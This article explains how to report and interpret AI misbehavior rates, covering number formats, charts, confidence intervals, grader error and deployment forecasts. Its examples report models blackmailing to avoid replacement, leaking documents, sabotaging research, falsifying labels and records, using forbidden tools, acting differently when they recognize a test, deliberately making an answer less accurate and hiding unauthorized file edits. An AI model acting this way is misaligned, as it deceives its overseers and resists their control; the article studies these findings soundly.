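Experiments on risk have mostly found that "1 in 20" seems more likely than "5 in 100", which researchers call the 1-in-X effect. Ratio bias suggests the opposite, because 5 is more than 1. In one experiment that Pighin and colleagues cite, more people said they would cancel a trip when the chance of catching an infectious disease was "1 in 13" than when it was "10 in 130". In another, people were less willing to vacation in a country where "1 in 3811" people had tested positive for COVID-19 than in one where "26 out of 100,000" had.

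Pighin and colleagues tested whether the effect held when people could lose real money. They gave £1 to each of 1,039 participants across a series of online studies. Participants could give up 5 pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. On average, both options cost 5 pence. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was described as "1 in 20" than when it was described as "5 in 100".

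The effect persisted when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better choice on average, but disappeared at 7 pence. A format can therefore influence a close decision but may not matter when one option is clearly better.

Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for the 1-in-X effect as strong. Of the 22 findings they considered, 16 showed the effect, a few of them only under some conditions. They also found at least moderate evidence that it influences what people do or intend to do, which they found for only two other effects, those of anecdotes and framing.

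Nobody has a settled explanation for the 1-in-X effect. One possibility is that a single case is easy to imagine, so "1 in 20" makes readers think of one particular victim. Researchers also don't know when this effect will outweigh ratio bias. Findings on whether the size of the denominator alone changes how large a chance seems are inconsistent, though most show no effect.

The 1-in-X format also makes rates harder to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), another review from the Making Numbers Meaningful project, found strong evidence that people can calculate differences more easily from rates per 100 or per 1,000 than from 1-in-X rates. The European side-effect bands use the 1-in-X format, so an AI developer who borrows their tenfold steps should probably rewrite them as percentages or rates per 100,000.

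### One denominator for both rates

In the 1-in-X format, 1% and 50% are "1 in 100" and "1 in 2". The first number is the same in both, so a reader who neglects denominators will see no difference. Raw counts can also mislead. If one model misbehaved in 1 of 100 runs and another in 5 of 10, a reader who compares only the first numbers will think the second model misbehaves five times as often, when the true ratio is 50. If both rates are given with the same denominator, as "1 of 100" and "50 of 100", the first numbers show the true ratio.

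OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave both models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and counted the runs in which they falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

The system card also gives these figures as percentages, 0.17% and 36%, which show that Sol falsified labels about 212 times as often. Someone who skims the counts might conclude that it did so only about twice as often. Per 10,000 runs, the figures are 17 and 3,600. A report should still give the original counts, because "3,600 per 10,000" might suggest that Apollo tested Sol 10,000 times rather than 100, and 100 runs give a much less precise estimate.

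Another result in the same system card is easier to read. AISI tested Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The denominators are almost equal, so readers can easily see that the first rate was about 30 times the second.

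The denominators must also use the same unit. If one rate is per reply and another is per working day, expressing both "per 1,000" makes them look comparable, but a working day may contain hundreds of replies.

### Half as many flags

The choice between relative and absolute differences has a larger effect than the choice between percentages and frequencies. A relative difference divides one rate by another, as in "half as many", and an absolute difference subtracts one from the other.

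OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released Astra, reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. It gives only this relative difference, not the number of flags either model received.

For the system card, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn for every task. An AI monitor then rated any misaligned behavior on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at level 4.

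OpenAI could have reported this result in at least four ways, all of them accurate:

| Wording | What a reader is likely to think |
|---|---|
| Astra received 53% fewer higher-severity flags than Sol. | Astra is much safer, but there is no way to tell how often either model misbehaves. |
| The rate of higher-severity flags fell by 0.07 percentage points. | Almost nothing changed. |
| Astra received no higher-severity flag in 99.94% of tasks, compared with 99.87% for Sol. | Both models are nearly perfect, and there is little to choose between them. |
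| In the same 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 higher-severity flags and Sol received 73 (about 63 and 135 per 100,000). | These flags are rare for both models and about half as common for Astra. |

Research on medical treatments supports the prediction for the first wording. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that a treatment seems more effective when readers see a relative difference. In 14 of 17 findings, a relative reduction in risk also influenced people's intentions more than the two rates or the absolute difference between them. For example, people are more likely to choose a treatment described as halving their risk than one described as reducing it from 10% to 5%.

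The third wording relies on framing. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a bad event seems less likely when readers see the chance of avoiding it.

Readers can't tell from a relative difference alone whether a rate is high or low. "Half as many" would describe a drop in a model's blackmail rate from 96% to 48% just as accurately as a drop from 0.002% to 0.001%. Someone who reads only the overview therefore can't tell whether higher-severity flags affect one task in three or one in a thousand. The technology news site Forkast reported the relative figure as a "53% reduction in high-severity misalignment flags".

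Relative differences also depend on which model is the baseline. Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol, which means Sol received 115% more than Astra. A writer can therefore choose the 53% figure to praise the new model or the 115% figure to condemn the old one.

The lower-severity flags show that a smaller relative reduction can be a much larger absolute one. Astra received level 1 or 2 flags in 13.62% of tasks and Sol in 19.46%. This relative reduction of 30% is smaller than the 53% for higher-level flags, but it represents about 3,170 fewer flagged tasks, compared with 39 fewer higher-level flags. The higher-severity result may still matter more, since deleting someone's data does much more damage than overstating confidence in an answer. Readers need the counts to weigh severity against frequency.

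A relative difference still helps a customer choose between the two models. If Astra replaced Sol on the same work and the simulation was accurate, the number of higher-severity flags would fall by about half, however many there had been before. But the customer needs the absolute rates to decide whether either model is safe enough.

The two rates are easier to read as 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks than as 0.063% and 0.135%. Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted percentages most when they had no more than one digit after the decimal point. Additional digits also made the chance seem larger. Some of OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior in ordinary use also have a denominator of 100,000.

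In the 1-in-X format, the rates would be about 1 in 1,600 for Astra and 1 in 740 for Sol. This format might make both models seem more dangerous, and it could also exaggerate the improvement. In a study that Pighin and colleagues cite, participants could donate to one of two campaigns against fatal illnesses. More chose the campaign that would reduce deaths "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" than the one that would reduce them "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000", although the reductions were the same.

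### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small shapes, with color marking the cases where something happened. For a 4% rate, a grid of 100 has four colored icons and 96 white ones. Readers can see both parts of the fraction at once, which makes the denominator harder to neglect.

The white icons, which represent the unaffected cases, are essential. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems smaller when shown in a full icon array than when given as a number, and larger when the picture shows only the colored icons. Benda and colleagues found that leaving out the unaffected cases also makes the difference between two probabilities seem larger and has more influence on what people intend to do. A row of 34 red squares above a row of 73 would exaggerate both the danger of the two models and the difference between them, because it would leave out the more than 54,000 tasks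 that white icons would represent.

Adding a full icon array to a rate such as "4 in 100" generally didn't change how large the chance seemed or how much it worried people. A developer can therefore print both without much risk of distorting readers' sense of the rate. Readers perceived the same chance whether the icons were blocks or human figures, and usually whether the colored icons were together or scattered.

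Icon arrays may also help readers tell probabilities apart, according to *Too Worried to Judge*. Participants in this experiment saw either icons or written frequencies, and rated the probability of breast cancer in one scenario and of hypertension in another, where the correct probability was different. The average ratings for the two scenarios were 1.3 points apart with icons, a reliable difference, and 0.5 points apart with written frequencies, which was not reliable. Participants also found the icons easier to understand.

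Ancker and colleagues' review is less encouraging. Two of the three findings it covered showed no difference between numbers and graphics in how well readers told probabilities apart. The third showed an improvement when a large icon array accompanied the numbers.

Icon arrays work best for the high rates that are common in stress tests. In a grid of 100, a 1% blackmail rate is one colored icon and a 50% rate is half the grid. Astra's rate of higher-severity flags would be less than a tenth of one icon. Showing it with whole icons would require a grid of 10,000 with about six colored, which readers would struggle to find on a printed page. Larger grids may also change how readers react, since in one experiment they made people more worried about two rare side effects of a medicine but not about two more common ones.

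### Linear and logarithmic charts

Bar charts have a similar problem with small rates. On a linear chart 10 centimeters tall that runs from 0 to 100%, the bar for a 50% rate is 5 centimeters high and the bar for a 1% rate is 1 millimeter high, which shows the ratio between them correctly. But Astra's bar for higher-severity flags would be about 0.06 millimeters high and Sol's about 0.13, so both would look like zero.

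A designer could make the bars visible by ending the axis at 0.15%. Astra's bar would then be about 4 centimeters high and Sol's 9. The ratio would still be correct, but both rates would look large to anyone who didn't read the axis. Like the rows of red squares, the chart would leave out nearly all of the tasks in which nothing went wrong.

On a logarithmic scale, each step along the axis multiplies the rate by the same amount. An axis from 0.001% to 100% has five tenfold steps. On a chart 10 centimeters tall, each step takes up 2 centimeters, so the chart can show rates from both ordinary use and stress tests.

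However, such a chart makes high rates look too similar. The bar for 1% would be 6 centimeters high and the bar for 50% would be 9.4, so a reader comparing them would think the first rate was almost two thirds of the second. The heights also depend on where the axis starts. If it started at 0.1%, the 1% bar would be only a little over a third as tall as the 50% bar. A logarithmic axis can't start at zero, so it can't show the result of a test that found no misbehavior.

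Experiments with logarithmic scales have had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems larger and worries people more when it appears on a logarithmic line with other risks than when it is written as "1 in X". They caution that the other risks, rather than the scale, may have caused this. Keller and Siegrist found that a logarithmic line that included the population's average risk helped highly numerate people tell probabilities apart but did not help less numerate people.

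A logarithmic chart suits specialists better than general readers. It should mark each rate with a dot, because readers tend to compare the heights of bars, and on a logarithmic scale those heights aren't proportional to the rates. For a general audience, a linear chart from 0 to 100% works well for stress-test rates. Rates far below 1% are probably clearest in a small table that gives them all per 100,000 tasks.

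## The test conditions and sampling error behind a rate

A clearly reported misbehavior rate can still mislead readers. The same model can produce very different rates under different test conditions, and with few runs, chance alone can put the measured rate far from the true one.

### One model, many blackmail rates

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, the source of Claude Opus 4's 96% rate, tested 16 models in a simulated company. The researchers varied whether the company was about to replace the model and whether the goal they had given the model conflicted with the company's plans. They ran each model 100 times per condition. The table gives the blackmail rates for four of the models.

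| Model | Replacement threat and conflicting goal | Replacement threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

Grok 3 Beta and GPT-4.1 look equally dangerous in the first column, but only Grok 3 Beta still used blackmail without the conflicting goal. Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate fell from 65% to 1% without that goal. A reader who saw only the 65% would form a very different opinion of the model from one who saw only the 1%.

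To test conflicting goals without a threat, the researchers used another scenario, in which the model's goal conflicted with the company's and the model could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, in 57% when it was to serve American interests, and in 2% when it was to put ethical principles first.

Small changes to the prompt also affected blackmail rates. Adding a direct instruction against such behavior lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed with the original prompt, but a small addition raised its rate to 12%.

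Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They did not do the same for other companies' models, so the study can't show which company's models are most prone to blackmail. But most of the other models also had high rates, so the behavior was not unique to Claude.

A 2026 replication ran the blackmail scenario on 22 models, and two other scenarios on some of them, with 100 runs per condition. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models it covered, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs in every condition tested, even when they were told that nobody would review their actions. Some other models still had very high blackmail rates, including DeepSeek V3.2 at 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95%. A low rate in one scenario did not guarantee a low rate in another. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never used blackmail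 but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 91% in the replication, compared with 80% in Anthropic's study. If the true rate had been the same both times, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The replication used different software and a different AI grader, and either could have contributed to the gap.

### Pressure and blocked paths

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested how 12 models behaved under increasing pressure. Each task came with a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result, and the safe tool always returned an error. At pressure level 0, the model received only the task. If it didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages that raised the pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a larger financial loss.

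The researchers also repeated the test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, but did not change its function or the warnings against using it. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of tasks in which each used the forbidden tool.

| Model | Level 0 | By level 12 | By level 12, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
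| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same rate at level 0, but by level 12 Gemini's was more than six times as high.

Some of the increase may come from extra opportunities rather than pressure. A model had up to 12 turns at level 0 but up to 156 by level 12, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted. However, Sehwag and colleagues found that a substantial share of the misuse, more than 90% for some models, came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages did have an effect.

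*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, published in November 2026, adapted these tasks for seven newer models and found no consistent effect of pressure. Whether the safe tool could still work mattered more. When it failed permanently instead of recovering after a wait, use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario and fell in none. The safe tool in PropensityBench never worked, which may account for part of the benchmark's high rates.

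The November study also had models fill in records, such as tax reports, from a set of facts. The average rate of false reporting rose from 1.2% to 24.8% when the researchers changed one rule so that following it would produce a record inconsistent with the facts. They conclude that a misbehavior rate describes a model under a particular condition, and that evaluators should report the rate with that condition and a capability reference, which shows whether the model was able to behave properly.

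A report on Claude Opus 4 that followed this advice could read, "The model used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs when it faced replacement and had a conflicting goal, in 86 of 100 when it only faced replacement, and in none when neither applied." This is one line longer than "up to 96%", but it shows readers how the rate changed with the test conditions.

### How far chance can move a rate

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with new scenarios and reported its rates more cautiously, with an interval around each one. Each model ran 20 times per scenario. One scenario tested for covert sabotage, in which a model changes a research project while presenting the work as normal. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, and the other ten models in none.

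Another 20 runs under identical conditions would probably produce a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Lynch and colleagues used the Wilson interval. If a model misbehaves in *k* of *n* runs and p is the observed rate *k*/*n*, the ends of the interval are

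[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

For Gemini's 11 of 20 runs, p is 0.55 and z²/(2n) is 0.096, which add up to 0.646. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.0124 + 0.0024), or about 0.238. The divisor is 1.192. The lower end is (0.646 − 0.238)/1.192, or 34%, and the upper end is (0.646 + 0.238)/1.192, or 74%. Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about one in three to nearly three in four.

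The same steps give about 1 to 24% for Kimi's 1 of 20 runs and 0 to 16% for each model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs.

A simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for such counts. For 1 of 20 runs, it gives −5 to 15%, although a rate can't be negative. For 0 of 20, it gives an interval from zero to zero, but 20 clean runs don't prove that the model never misbehaves. The Wilson formula avoids both problems.

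Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs but are too few to rank models by rate. In a scenario about fraud, GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval 43 to 82%) and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8 of 20 (22 to 61%). If the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

More runs would narrow the intervals but not make the ranking fair. The researchers searched for scenarios that made models misbehave, and they developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario in which it would misbehave.

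A confidence interval also applies only to the conditions the evaluators sampled. If a model misbehaves in 90% of runs in one scenario and never in nine others, 20 runs of each scenario give an average rate of 9%, with a Wilson interval of 6 to 14%. The model's rate in an eleventh scenario could still be zero or 90%, both outside that interval. To draw conclusions about new scenarios, evaluators need to calculate how much the rate varies between scenarios, and they have only ten observations for that, not 200.

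### When a test finds nothing

If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean result. If the true rate is p, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twenty clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 15%, 100 rule out rates above 3%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. The same calculation gives Sheahan and Carroll's figure of 0.003% for a sample of 100,000 conversations.

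For 20 clean runs, the Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 16%, while the rule of three gives 15%. They differ mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and splits the 5% error between both directions, while the rule of three puts it all on one side. Either is acceptable in a report that names the method used.

Combining zeros from different models can mislead readers. The ten models with no covert sabotage had 200 clean runs between them, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/200, or 1.5%. But this limit applies to their average rate, not to each model's rate. A model that sabotages 10% of the time has a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs.

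Each zero in the 22-model replication came from 100 runs, so the model's true rate in that condition could plausibly be 3%. These results therefore don't show that a model at 0% is safer than one at 1%.

### When 1% and 50% look the same

The next table shows how much the Wilson interval depends on the number of runs.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 to 43% |
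| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1 to 24% |
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 34 to 74% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.2 to 5.4% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5 to 17.4% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40 to 60% |

Twenty runs are plenty to tell a true rate of 1% from one of 50%. A model with a 1% rate has about a 98% chance of misbehaving in no more than one of the 20 runs, while a model with a 50% rate has a more than 99% chance of misbehaving in at least five.

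With five runs each, the evidence is much weaker. The 1% model will probably misbehave in none of its runs, and the 50% model will most likely misbehave in two or three. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the chance of a gap at least that large between two models with the same true rate. That chance is about 17% for 0 against 3 and about 44% for 0 against 2, so an evaluator could not confidently say that the models differed. With three runs, the 50% model has a one in eight chance of showing no misbehavior.

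Readers can't tell a 1% misbehavior rate from a 50% rate by reading a single published transcript. One person may test a model with a 1% rate 100 times and publish the only failure, while another tests a model with a 50% rate twice and does the same. Both publish the same kind of transcript, so readers also need to know the number of runs.

It takes more runs to distinguish rates that are closer together. With 20 runs each, models at 1% and 10% would typically have counts of 0 and 2, a difference too small to justify preferring one model over the other. With 100 runs each, the typical counts are 1 and 10, and the intervals in the table come close to overlapping but don't.

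### Errors by the grader

Lynch and colleagues point out that their intervals do not account for errors by the AI model that graded the runs. Running more tests narrows the interval but doesn't remove these errors, so the figure it surrounds may still be wrong.

Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of real misbehaviors and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean runs. If the true rate is p, the reported rate will on average be

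sp + f(1 − p)

A grader that catches 90% of misbehaviors and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs would give a rate of 46% for a model with a true rate of 50%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a model with a true rate of 1%, it would give 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged runs would be false alarms. For a model that never misbehaved, it would give 2%.

Grader error matters most for rare behaviors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports that every level 4 flag so far, the most severe its coding monitor can raise, has been a false positive or come from an artificial test of the monitor. A reader who saw only a count of these flags might conclude that the models had been carrying out broad misaligned plans.

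Control runs provide a partial check for false alarms. In the 2025 blackmail study, the grader found no blackmail by any of the 16 models when they faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal. False alarms must therefore have been rare, at least when models had little reason to misbehave.

A grader can also miss misconduct outside the category it checks for. Anthropic describes runs in which a model tried to harm the executive in some way other than blackmail. These runs lowered the blackmail rate even though the model misbehaved.

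An AI grader's errors may depend on what it is told people will do with its answers. Lynch and colleagues gave AI graders 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt said that developers would use a "no" to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that developers would train against behavior labeled "yes", it was wrong in 16.7%.

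A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in about three quarters of attempts, mostly because it declined to choose one. GPT-5.5, which also graded the runs behind the report's misbehavior rates, was wrong in 11.1% of attempts under the original definition. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so these error rates are not typical, but they show that a grader's accuracy on one kind of transcript may not carry over to another.

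Developers can estimate grader error by having people check a random sample of runs, including ones the grader marked as clean. If they publish *s* and *f*, readers can correct the reported rate by subtracting *f* and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. For the grader in the example, a reported 2.9% becomes (2.9 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 1%.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a large sample and a perfect grader only establish how a model behaves in the test. If the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test, its misbehavior rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

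In one version of the 2025 blackmail study, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. Across 500 runs, it used blackmail in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. These rates don't prove that recognizing the test made it behave better. The model's own answer determined which group each run fell into, and something else in its reasoning may have led it both to suspect a test and to refrain from blackmail. What it wrote may also not reflect what it internally represented.

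Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause. In the November 2026 study, telling models that they were being evaluated lowered the average rate of false reporting from 32.4% to 25.4% in one set of tasks, though most of the individual decreases were inconsistent between repetitions. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic had seen representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grow stronger during that model's training.

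Anthropic has sometimes decided that such a test is no longer worth reporting in full. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results for its blackmail scenario and two similar ones. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior there to match its behavior in real situations.

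In Apollo Research's test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The Wilson interval is about 0.11 to 0.27%, so sampling error is small, but a reader who saw only that interval would be far too confident in the result. Across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

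Evaluation awareness can also make a rate too high. When AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside a simulated cybersecurity exercise, the model often considered that the environment might not be real. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be harmed, the test overstates the danger. AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card. It noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before causing real incidents.

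One check is to recalculate the result without the runs in which a model mentioned a test. OpenAI did this for the simulated coding tasks in which Astra received 53% fewer higher-severity flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Among tasks in which neither model did, Astra received about 57% fewer flags. What the models said about tests therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but this method can't detect unstated awareness.

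A very low rate can also mean that a developer has fixed the behavior in one test without fixing its cause. In a test that tempted models to cheat on extremely hard cybersecurity problems, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Transformer quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found such drops to near zero discouraging because they suggested "papering over specific problems". OpenAI says it did not create training environments to target this test, and that it wrote several of its other tests after it had finished training Astra. Astra also did better than Sol on those tests, but in one it still tried to get around restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

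## From a rate to expected events, and when a small rate deserves alarm

To find out how many incidents a misbehavior rate implies, a reader has to multiply it by the amount of use. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time someone uses it, then over *n* uses

expected events = p × n

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second formula also assumes that the uses are independent.

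If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 replies, a million replies will contain ten misbehaviors on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At the same rate, a billion replies would contain about 10,000 misbehaviors.

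A behavior with a high stress-test rate can cause far fewer incidents in real use than one with a low rate in ordinary replies. Suppose a model uses blackmail in 50% of test runs where it faces replacement and has found a compromising secret, and real users put it in that position once in 10 million replies. A million replies would then contain, on average, 0.1 such situations and 0.05 acts of blackmail, so the chance of even one is about 5%. A behavior that occurs in 1 in 100,000 replies would produce 10 incidents over the same million, 200 times as many. The one-in-10-million figure is invented, and a stress test can't measure the real one, because it depends on how people use the model.

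The two formulas give similar answers only when p × n is small. A model that averages one harmful reply a day would still produce none on more than a third of days.

Over enough uses, a 1% rate and a 50% rate both make at least one misbehavior almost certain, so readers who only want to know whether the behavior will ever happen can treat them alike. In ten uses, the chance of at least one misbehavior is about 10% at the 1% rate and 99.9% at the 50% rate. In 1,000 uses, it is above 99.9% at both. But those 1,000 uses will produce about 10 incidents at the lower rate and about 500 at the higher one, a difference that matters to anyone who has to deal with them.

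### Forecasting a rate from real conversations

Customers often know roughly how much they will use a model, but its misbehavior rate in ordinary use is harder to find before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes how Williams and colleagues estimated it by replaying real conversations. Their method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
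2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for the listed behaviors. The number it flags per 100,000 replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to be working in the background. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 if the true rate were 10 per 100,000.

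They also compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed at least 1.5-fold between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). That is a small sample, and the gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

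Three of the usual test's six misses involved extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the test's prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 over the four releases. In another case, the share of unsafe replies to the test's prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A rising stress-test rate is therefore poor evidence that users will see more of a behavior.

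The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

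The forecast of a threefold increase in lying about tools was very accurate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. Over a million replies, OpenAI would have expected 17 cases but had 352.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this miss to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system, which they consider fixable. They estimate that with a perfect copy of that system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

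Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation, and was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviors. The simulation helped mainly when rates changed a lot. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The word "forecast" could mislead here, because the researchers analyzed the releases before GPT-5.4 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions before release but revised them afterward, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the real rates.

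OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it may miss misbehavior that develops over several turns. One advantage is that models rarely identify the simulated conversations as tests.

Work with tools is harder to simulate, because the new model may try to change files or send messages. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another AI model generate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool responses, a third model could no longer distinguish simulated work from real work. The flag counts that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came from a simulation of this kind.

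Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their conversations. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates. They were much less accurate for behaviors involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in chats that old. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is useful to an outside auditor with no other data, but too low to settle which model a customer should buy.

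### The case for alarm at a low rate

A single confirmed case can show that a model is able and sometimes inclined to do something people had only speculated about. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in a few instances during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. This happened in less than 0.001% of interactions, or fewer than 10 in a million.

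In one of these cases, the model used a method its instructions prohibited to get the exact answer to an estimation question, then reasoned that its final answer must not be too accurate. In another, it found a way to edit files without permission and kept its changes out of the files' edit history. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

Someone who relies on a model's own account of its work has reason to respond to these cases even if they are very rare, for example by keeping logs that the model can't edit. A low rate of concealment is also less reassuring than an equally low rate of spelling mistakes, because Anthropic could count only the concealment it detected. If its monitoring caught one case in ten, the true rate would be ten times the measured one. Anthropic adds that cover-ups might be more frequent where the opportunity is more obvious.

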